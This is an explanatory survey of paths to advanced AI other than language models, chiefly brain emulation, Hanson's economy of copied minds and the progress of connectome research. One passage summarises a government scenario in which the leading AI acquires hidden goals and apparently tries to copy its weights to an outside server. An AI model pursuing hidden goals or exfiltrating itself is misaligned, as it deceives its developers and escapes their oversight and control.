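# Non-language-model routes to advanced AI in scenarios of the future

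## What is a non-language-model route to advanced AI?

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The systems closest to it in 2026 are large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then usually tune by trial and reward. Most recent scenarios assume that advanced AI will develop from these models. A non-language-model route is a technical path to advanced AI in which something other than a language model supplies most of the system's general ability, such as a software copy of a human brain or a system that learns from video and movement. The route matters for planning because it can change who owns the system, how much notice the rest of the world gets and how the system fails.

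### Scenarios and the machines inside them

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, whereas a forecast is a claim about which outcome is likely. Climate researchers rely heavily on this distinction. Greenhouse-gas emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, considers them virtually impossible to predict accurately. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* therefore offered a range of contrasting futures. Under the definition the IPCC (2007) used, scenarios are alternative images of the future that carry no likelihoods. A scenario set is a group of scenarios that people write to compare and plan against. Some sets also include probabilities.

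Writing about AI includes both forecasts and scenarios, sometimes about nearly the same event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a pilot study in which forecasters judged how likely it was that AI would soon compress six years of progress, as measured by the years 2018 to 2024, into two. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. These are forecasts, so they can later be compared with what happened. The UK Government Office for Science (2026) also described a sudden acceleration in "Take-Off", one of the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, where the leading systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. The Office gave no likelihood for it. Officials are meant to test a policy against all five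 scenarios to find where it fails, and an improbable scenario can be more useful for this than a probable one.

Anyone who writes a scenario about advanced AI decides, knowingly or not, what kind of system the AI is. The IPCC's glossary, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, defines a scenario as resting partly on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, and its first example of a driving force is the rate of technological change. In an AI scenario, technology is the main driving force. "Take-Off" never states that its AI is a large trained network of today's kind, but the details make this clear. Progress comes partly from scaling existing architectures. Companies pay people to record their screens while they work, because the recordings can be used as training data. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried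 to copy its weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, to an outside server. Much of this would not apply if the system were a simulated human brain. It would have no training run in which to acquire a hidden goal, because it would start with the goals of the person whose brain was scanned.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They describe four main scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and they too assign no probabilities. They treat the scaling of deep learning as the central driver of the past decade's progress. Since 2010, the number of parameters in leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year, the training data 2.6-fold, and the computing power for training more than fourfold. The scenarios differ far more in the speed of progress than in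 the kind of machine. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028, partly because current architectures reach their limits, and the outlook to 2040 suggests that transformative AI would need fundamentally new ones. The Office does not describe these new architectures, but a non-language-model route could provide one.

A paradigm is the family of learning methods that dominates AI research at a given time. The present one is deep learning, mostly with the transformer, a type of neural network that weighs how much each part of its input matters to the others. A route is a technical way of reaching advanced AI, named after whatever supplies most of the general ability. A non-language-model route can therefore still belong to the present paradigm, as an agent that learned from video with deep networks would.

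### How machines learn

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they gather an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and articles and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual training task, which is to predict the next token. Given "The kettle had boiled, so she made the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "tea" a little more probable and "bridge" a little less. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, gives the model broad information about whatever people write about. The name "language model" is now also applied to models that process more than text. *Agentic Large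 Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM", where the context allows, for any large transformer that processes language, code, images or commands to tools.

In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Sometimes the rewards reflect what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming a checking program can often do the marking, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes that arrangement as standard practice: the reward R(y) is 1 if the answer y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then seeks the weights θ that maximise the expected reward,

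J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where the average runs over problems from a training set and over the answers that the model gives to them. With rewards of 1 and 0 this is simply the share of correct answers. A model that solves 30 problems in 100 scores 0.3, and training raises the probability of whatever token sequences earned the points.

The two stages are examples of two general ways of learning, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a system learns by copying recorded behaviour. Driving software trained on logs of human drivers, who brake before corners, learns to brake where they did. A language model in pre-training learns from human writing in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial, guided by a numerical reward. The driving software takes many corners, skids in some of them, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. The reward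 function is the rule that turns each outcome into a number, perhaps one point for every metre on the road and minus a hundred for a skid.

A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the present state and an action. For a wet road, a speed of 90 kilometres an hour and a sharp left turn, it would predict a skid, and the software could reject the turn without trying it. The cornering example comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Chatellier (2026) quotes in *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data-protection authority. LeCun argues that a car might need thousands of trials to learn what a person can foresee from an intuitive grasp of physics. Researchers still dispute the term, and some use it for any internal understanding of how the world works. The narrower definition requires a model to predict the results of actions, so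 Chatellier excludes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, whose videos are fixed and can't show what a different action would have led to.

### Five alternatives

Brain emulation would produce a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Writers on the subject call such a model an em. Its abilities would come from that person's life and education, and its makers would not need to understand how those abilities work.

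A brain-like reinforcement learner would learn continually from its own experience, using algorithms like the brain's and a built-in reward function. Its designers would write the algorithms and the reward function, and nearly everything else would come from experience.

A world-model agent would choose its actions by simulating their results in a world model learned mainly from video, sensors and action. One of the best-known advocates of this approach is LeCun, who left Meta, where he was head of fundamental AI research, to found the start-up AMI in Paris.

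A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs. Its designers hope it can handle messy input, as neural networks do, and work in steps that people can check, as symbolic programs do.

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is the engineer Eric Drexler's model of a world in which general ability comes from many bounded AI services, including services that build new services. No single agent needs every ability. A customer might get a contract from one service and a bridge design from another.

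Drexler's CAIS model is a way of organising capabilities, whereas the other four routes (emulations, brain-like learners, world-model agents and neurosymbolic systems) are kinds of machine. CAIS leaves open what runs inside each service. A company could sell a thousand services that are all separately tuned copies of the same language model, each with a fixed task and a fixed budget, and this would be both a services world and a language-model world. Emulated brains could also provide the services. CAIS belongs among the alternatives because it drops another common assumption of AI scenarios, that the general ability ends up in one agent with its own goals.

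### Where the border runs

Real systems mix components, so a system's route depends on which component supplies most of its general ability. General ability here means the breadth of tasks the system can take on, including tasks nobody prepared it for. One way to identify the main component is to imagine replacing the components one at a time with crude substitutes and to consider how much of that breadth would remain.

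A language model that calls a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, is neurosymbolic only in a loose sense. The model chooses the lemmas and writes the steps, and the checker accepts or rejects them. The checker depends on the model for proofs to check, while the model could still draft a letter, repair a program and write proofs on its own, though with more mistakes. The system is therefore a language model with a tool, much like the agents that van Duijn and colleagues define as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that calls tools and keeps track of the work. This classification holds even if the checker also supplied the pass-or-fail rewards during training, because the resulting ability is in the model's weights. It would change if an explicit symbolic search did most of the problem-solving across many subjects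 and the network only suggested where to look.

A household robot is harder to classify. Suppose someone tells it to clean the kitchen. A language model turns the instruction into a goal (plates in the cupboard, counter dry), and a planner finds the movements by predicting the result of each in a world model. One test is to replace the language model with a set of photographs of tidy kitchens from which the owner picks one. If the robot still copes with unfamiliar rooms and objects, the planner was supplying most of the ability, and the robot is a world-model agent with a language interface. In some current robots, the language model and planner can't be separated this way. They use vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which a single model takes in the instruction and the sensor data and generates the motor commands. Much of such a model's knowledge of kitchens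 may come from text and captioned pictures, and if it does, the robot should be classed with the language models.

Whether a system counts as a non-language-model route can also depend on what it is used for. Chatellier recounts that Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden segments, and that it can answer questions about a film once its makers connect it to a language model. It learned about motion without text, but the ability to discuss what the film means, or anything outside it, presumably comes from the language model. A robot arm that runs on V-JEPA 2 could therefore count as a non-language-model system, while a chatbot that uses it to watch videos might not.

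Language models could also discover a different kind of AI that replaces them. Work on automating AI research is well under way. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to propose improvements in how developers build language models. Testing every proposal would take a costly training run, so the method rewards the model according to a predicted gain and only occasionally checks the predictions against real experiments. This work produces a better language model, so the route stays the same. But if such agents discovered a learning algorithm that needs no human text and soon surpassed them, the new system would not be a language model under the rule, because the agents would be its builders, as human researchers are today, and not its parts. Its origin would still matter to a scenario writer, because the companies with the best language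 models would probably have the discovery first, and its date would depend on how fast those models improved.

Any system that starts from text prediction is usually called a language model. This convention works for now, but it may stop working if trial and reward one day supply most of a system's general ability, because the name would then describe the system's origin better than its nature. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

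### What to ask of every route

Cost largely determines who builds and controls language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. A route that relied on brain scanners, fleets of robots, or one clever algorithm and modest hardware would favour different owners, and might give governments fewer points at which to intervene.

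The Government Office for Science advises policymakers to ask, for each scenario, what they would have to measure to know they were moving towards it. Outsiders can measure a good deal about language models, from the construction of data centres to scores on public tests, although companies disclose little about the systems they use only in-house. These measures might show no sign of progress on a route whose decisive step was a finding in neuroscience.

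Some dangers, such as theft or a race between states, would come with any powerful machine, but others depend on how it learns. A system that imitates people can pick up their faults along with their skills, while one that maximises a reward function may find a way to score well that its designers never wanted.

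## What would an economy of emulated brains look like?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, argues that once factories can produce workers as easily as computers, wages will fall to roughly the cost of running a computer, and the economy will grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. He described this scenario in a magazine essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), returned to it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). The essay calls emulated brains "uploads" and the book calls them "ems", but the scenario hardly changed.

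### What Hanson assumes

Hanson assumes that engineers can make ems and that anyone with spare hardware can copy one or change its speed. He compares making an em to moving an old program onto a new machine. A programmer can do this without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers would need good models of synapses and cells, but they could make only small tweaks to the mind. Ems would therefore keep human motives, habits and weaknesses, which is Hanson's reason for applying human economics and psychology to them.

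He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, since otherwise employers would have much less use for ems. He mostly assumes competitive markets and light regulation.

Hanson estimates that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall, as quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). Alexander thought even this relied on a generous view of long-range forecasting. One of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting was a set of 28 predictions about the next century that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900, but Alexander judged only eight of them even somewhat correct. The book's argument about wages deserves far more confidence than its pages on em swearing and cooling pipes, because it needs fewer assumptions.

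### From copying to subsistence wages

The 1994 essay describes an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with all her skills but without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until the expected wage falls to the lowest income at which they consider life worth living. Even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones could fill the profession, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

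Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients spend $10 billion a year on contract law regardless of what lawyers charge, and that 100,000 human lawyers earn an average of $100,000 each from it. Running an emulated lawyer, or em, costs $10,000 a year, including hardware, energy, cooling and interest on the loan that funds it. The first copy earns far more than it costs, so lenders fund more copies.

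| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Wage minus an em's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 200,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Human lawyers who need $30,000 to live would leave once the profession grew past about 333,000 lawyers. Copying would stop at a million ems, who would do ten times the original work for the same total fee, because one more copy could not earn its $10,000 running cost. A different pattern of demand would change the number of copies but not the wage at which copying stops. If the running cost later halved, copying would resume until the wage fell to $5,000.

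The example holds the price of hardware fixed. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lets it vary in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). In the market he describes, new copies bid up the price of computing until it meets the falling wage, so the owners of computers would collect part of what the workers lose.

It is less clear how close wages would come to running costs. Hanson's book puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once investors have scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful tweaks. In the example, that allows wages of up to $40,000. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, considers whether wages would end up 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50 per cent. The difference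 matters a great deal to the ems, because the lawyer could afford some time off on $15,000 but almost none on $10,100.

Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without such a collapse. Hanson's 2008 article explains this by picturing tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. When the sea covers a task, the people who did it lose out, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, cut the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and designers. Ems would be about as good as humans at nearly everything, so once they were cheap enough, the sea would cover a wide plateau of jobs almost at once. A few jobs might remain, such as serving rich people who want a human waiter.

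Hanson's formal growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, has the same two phases. Human wages first rise with computer productivity, then can fall as computers replace workers. Trammell and Korinek, who study AI in general, find that full automation of production would reliably raise growth and shrink labour's share of income. But wages could still rise or fall, depending on factors the lawyer example leaves out, such as returns to scale and the importance of natural resources.

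### How fast would it grow?

An investor today can double the number of factories but can't double the number of workers to go with them. In a standard textbook formula, output is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and a is capital's share of income. If a is one third, roughly the figure for rich countries, doubling K alone raises output by about 26 per cent. If factories also make the workers, K and L double together and so does Y. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly factories can reproduce, at least until land or raw materials, which the formula omits, run short.

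Hanson estimates this speed partly from history. By his account, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry, and the transitions to farming and industry raised the growth rate roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. He wrote in 2008 that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own figures of 250 and 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months.

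Hanson's other estimate, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a hostile review for Econlib (2016), comes from manufacturing. A 3D printer had made half its own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in five weeks. The book settles on a doubling time of one month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim" and argues that zoning laws, scarce resources and any crucial task that ems did badly would all hold the economy back.

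Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people did eventually overcome those obstacles. Caplan answered in a second Econlib post that monthly doubling requires an economy to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He put the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems arrived. That is very low for a process nobody has seen, but two past transitions and the printer example are thin evidence for monthly doubling in particular. The case for unusually fast growth is much stronger than the case for any specific rate. An early version of Hanson's own formal model, with conservative parameters, had the economy growing around 40 per cent a year, which means doubling about every two years.

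Most of the new output would go to sustaining the ems rather than to goods for humans. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what the ems would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mainly produces the means of subsistence. For ems, these are computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

This growth would seem slow to typical ems because they would run much faster than humans. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and he takes 1,000 times as typical. Such an em would experience about 83 years in a calendar month, so an economy that doubled monthly would seem to it to grow by less than 1 per cent a year. Hanson suggests that the whole em era might last only a year or two in human time, which typical ems would experience as one or two thousand years.

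### Owners, clans and retirees

In 2008 Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Investors would choose the first people to scan carefully, looking for those who were flexible, cooperative and productive. Because the early scans would destroy the brain, he expects the first subjects to be workers at the peak of their careers. Their copies would gain experience and a track record before rivals appeared, and in the 1994 essay he imagined billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads taking almost every kind of job. He used this to argue against delay. If politicians held up scanning, computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so the first ems would be faster and easier to copy when they came, and latecomers would find it harder to catch up.

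The copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. A clan would raise money, negotiate over work and accept legal liability as a unit, and it could advise members using the records of copies who had faced the same choice. Clans would do most of their work through "spurs", copies that are created at the start of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once and has the rested state saved. A fresh copy operates until it tires, then the hospital deletes it and starts another. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the copies lose anything they learn on the job.

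Wages would make up a larger share of world income than they do now, but ems would spend much of their earnings on hardware, power, cooling and space, so the people who owned these things would prosper. In the 2008 article, the wealth of landowners and of businesses that build, maintain or supply machines grows about as fast as the economy.

Ordinary humans would own nearly everything at the start, and Hanson expects them to live like comfortable retirees, far from the hot, dense em cities. Their share of total wealth would shrink, but the amount they owned would grow quickly. But in the essay, most people gain only if they hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if a large part of upload wages goes to repaying those loans. A person who owned nothing but the ability to work would lose almost everything. Hanson advised diversifying early, perhaps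 by exchanging part of one's future wages for shares in a fund. If governments had to act, he preferred that they tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying, though he admitted that political systems often fail to find such bargains.

Caplan doubted that the retirees would be safe for long. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, and he calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 per cent a year. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what came after the em era. He is hopeful because ems and humans would share courts, banks and friendships, and because ems who robbed humans would endanger the rules protecting their own retired copies. Caplan's figure assumes that the risk never falls as institutions mature. But Hanson also thinks that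 instability in em civilisation would limit how long slow ems, and humans with them, could expect to live.

### Could copies act as one?

Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations far more tightly bound than Hanson's clans, whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist being deleted. With wages near subsistence, even a modest advantage in productivity would let groups whose members accepted deletion outbid everyone else for hardware.

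The same technique could produce loyalty. A government could test one saved mind exhaustively, staff its army and police with copies, and replace each copy before its values drifted. Shulman imagined one such officer for every other resident, enough to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Joint teams of copies from rival states could also police treaties, and he thought this might eventually produce a single world authority. In war, a society of superorganisms might accept retaliation that killed 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them once it had built new hardware.

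In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that evolution and human history show strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs may drift apart in their values, and an organisation that keeps returning to one template loses most of what the copies learn. He thought property, contracts and trade could deliver most of Shulman's gains, since an em can agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. This is a good answer for firms but a weaker one for rival states, as in Shulman's cases of war and treaty inspection, because they have no court above them to enforce a contract.

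### Would ems accept such lives?

Hanson argues that an em economy would need only a few people willing to work for bare subsistence, or to stop existing at the end of a shift, though most people today would refuse. Investors would lend to capable people who valued life even when it was hard, and those people's copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. These copies might regard the end of a spur much as people today regard a party they were too drunk to remember. Hanson adds that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion, and could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings.

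Caplan asked why owners wouldn't simply use pain to make ems work. Hanson accepted that em slavery was possible but thought it would be uncommon, because low wages would leave little profit in owning a worker, and threats seem to help only with routine physical labour. Caplan objected that the research on threats covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly. That is a single case, but nobody has studied workers whom an owner can copy, test and reset. Hanson himself had warned in 1994 that pirates might copy a stolen mind millions of times and torture the copies into working. Selection explains how employers would find enough willing ems, but it can't guarantee that the ems' lives would go well.

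Caplan also thought that employers would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little private life, which would make Hanson's chapters on em romance and religion irrelevant. Hanson had suggested something similar in 2008, that the workforce might consist of a few very docile minds, each copied trillions of times. Such ems would be unlikely to rebel, and Caplan accepted that this weakened his warning about expropriation.

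### Could governments stop the copying?

In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected voters to react fiercely to competition from "machine-people" and thought some governments might ban uploading or copying, but a ban in one country would only move the work to another. By 2008 he predicted that without harsh global enforcement, the profits would create a huge black market. In the book he allows that strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage. Shulman added a military reason to doubt national bans. If an unregulated economy doubled every few weeks, its government could soon overpower those that had held back.

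Hanson's black-market argument doesn't support his full scenario. Smugglers might run thousands of illegal ems in hidden data centres, and that might be enough to lower wages in some trades. But an economy that doubled every month would need power stations, factories and dense new cities, which governments could see and tax. The full scenario therefore needs at least one government that welcomes ems and can protect them. The pressure on other states would then depend on how fast that government's em economy grew, so the dispute over doubling times also matters for politics.

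### Would other AI replace the ems?

In Hanson's account, the em era ends when people or ems build human-level AI at a competitive price, or learn enough about the brain to redesign it. In a talk, also called *The Age of Em*, he explained why he thought such AI was far off. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come towards human ability in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. When Alexander questioned in his review whether ems would arrive before human-level AI, Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that the scenario's likelihood was a side topic on which he claimed less expertise.

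This assumption has held up worse than any other in the scenario. Hanson extrapolated from the slow accumulation of better software, but language models gained their breadth from training on text. Redesigned brains might not be far off either. Bayesian Investor points out that if small changes to an emulated bonobo could produce a superhuman mind, brains would be much easier to improve than Hanson supposes.

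Even if ems came first, their speed could shorten their era by bringing human-level AI sooner. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could do four centuries of research in less than five months, if thinking time were the only limit. Hanson still expects the em economy to double many times before human-level AI appears, and ems at that speed would experience even a few months as centuries.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about wages for artificial workers of any kind, whether or not they have human minds. The world's supply of computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling physical capital such as the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If the number of AI workers grew much faster than the physical capital they needed, each additional worker would add less to output, and wages would fall.

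## How close is brain emulation, and would it be safer?

Hanson's economy needs a working emulation of a human brain. By late 2025 nobody had built a faithful emulation of any brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for safety because a copy that only imitates a decent person may stop acting like one in a situation the diary didn't cover.

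### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one cell or merged two. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The method works for a fly but is far too slow and expensive for a human. Images of one human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and the world's total storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Compression might shrink the images 128-fold, so proofreading is probably the bigger obstacle. Electron microscopes also reveal little of the brain's chemistry, such as which receptors are at a synapse, and this chemistry helps determine what each connection does.

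Researchers then have to turn the map into a working model by finding out how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs and how both change with experience. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls this functionalization and treats it as largely independent of scanning, so scans could become cheap while functionalization remained unsolved. Researchers usually fit the missing numbers to recordings of a living brain. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual electrical pulses. In the mouse, scattered light hides single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres, and full recordings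 of a human brain will probably never be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning in small animals how structure and molecules determine function, then inferring a human brain's function from its scan.

The computing power needed to run the model depends on how much detail it can leave out. The best-known estimates for a human brain, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. That roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford for specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology (*Brain Emulation Roadmap*). AI Impacts (2015) lists the figures for the three levels of detail that the workshop participants found most plausible. The last column below compares them with a machine of 10^20 FLOPS, about the theoretical peak of AI company xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in low-precision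 arithmetic.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOPS for one brain in real time | Best possible speed at 10^20 FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Which neurons fire, and when | 10^18 | 100 times human speed |
| Electrophysiology | Also the electrical state of cell membranes | 10^22 | 1/100 of human speed |
| Metabolites | Also the concentrations of key chemicals | 10^25 | 1/100,000 of human speed |

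These figures date from 2008, and nobody has yet established which level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom extended the trend in computing and expected adequate hardware for a spiking network by 2019 and for electrophysiology by 2033. The supercomputer El Capitan now exceeds 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPS, so processing power no longer rules out the least demanding level. Memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly and are now the tighter limits. New estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues put a moderately detailed human model within reach of a cluster like Colossus. But they left out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories and would be a poor worker in Hanson's economy.

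### From worm to human

Researchers have been trying to emulate the worm *C. elegans* for longer than any other animal. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Nearly four decades later, BAAIWorm, one of the most complete models, could reproduce basic sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl. That is a small part of what real worms do, since they also sleep, search for food and learn which smells to avoid. Randi and colleagues found one reason for the slow progress when they stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses.

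The most impressive result so far is a model of the fruit fly brain. The FlyWire project mapped an adult brain of about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, which took 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the map to model over 127,400 simple neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. They adjusted only one number, a strength that applied to every synapse, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then tested 164 predictions from the model about feeding and grooming against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. Wiring alone evidently determines much of how these circuits behave. But the simulated neurons do not fire until stimulated, the model has no body, and it omits most of the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond. Shiu also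 co-wrote the 2025 report and holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company, so independent replication would be valuable.

Videos of simulated flies that walk and fly can make the brain models look more advanced than they are. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulated fly body that copies real manoeuvres, but its controller is an artificial neural network trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. A 2024 version of NeuroMechFly, another simulated fly, included a model based on a connectome, but used it only to process vision while following another fly. The strength of a claim to have emulated fly behaviour therefore depends on how much of the movement comes from the copied brain and how much from a trained controller.

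The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse and then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The scan covers roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but only 0.2 per cent of the brain. By January 2025, proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a deep network on recordings from mouse visual cortex. It predicts how the neurons respond to new films but contains no map of their wiring, so it is a simulation in the report's terms.

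Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a cluster of 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the connections from medical scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so the project was much more a test of computers than of our understanding of the brain.

### What would give warning?

The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, reconstructing the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and the human brain's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1 each, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which a large government could pay. Neurons in the mouse cortex are harder to trace than fly neurons, and proofreading one neuron's local branches can take 40 hours, or about $400 at outsourced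 wages. Both the time and the cost could fall quickly. Januszewski and colleagues (2025) report that their AI system, PATHFINDER, raises proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images, though others still need to confirm this on different tissue.

The scanning would be hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes. At current speeds, a human brain would need about 30,000 microscopes working for a decade.

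Outsiders can also judge progress by experiments that link a synapse's appearance to its behaviour. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. An emulation would need similar rules for many cell types, and for how synapses change over hours and days. The zebrafish benchmark ZAPBench may soon show how much a wiring map helps predict neural activity. It contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, and models must predict 30 seconds of activity from the previous 10. Its makers also plan to release that fish's connectome, which models could then use.

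A model that predicts behaviour its makers never used to fit it would be the most telling sign of progress. Shiu's model does this for a few circuits. A stronger test would be to give a model of a whole worm or fly a simulated body, put it in a new environment, switch off chosen neurons and check whether it fails in the same way as the animal. A mouse model that learned a maze over several days would be a much larger step, because its synapses would have to change correctly. Governments that waited for an emulated mouse might act too late, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect that success to trigger massive investment in human emulation. On the present evidence, a human emulation within ten years looks very unlikely unless AI greatly accelerates the work.

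### The case for emulation

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) argues that the world would be safer if emulation came before other human-level AI. He compares emulation with AI that programmers design from scratch and with brain-like AI, which uses some of the brain's principles without copying a particular person's brain.

Eth's main premise is that an emulation inherits human values. The designers of an AI built from scratch would have to specify fairness or happiness, or find a reliable way to teach them. A copy of a compassionate person would already care about both. This works only if the copy accurately reproduces the features of the brain that underlie those values. Some brain injuries change a person's character but leave speech and reasoning largely intact, and a modelling error could do the same. Eth expects minor errors to be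 tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances. That is plausible for random noise, but less so for a systematic mistake, such as modelling one type of receptor wrongly throughout the brain.

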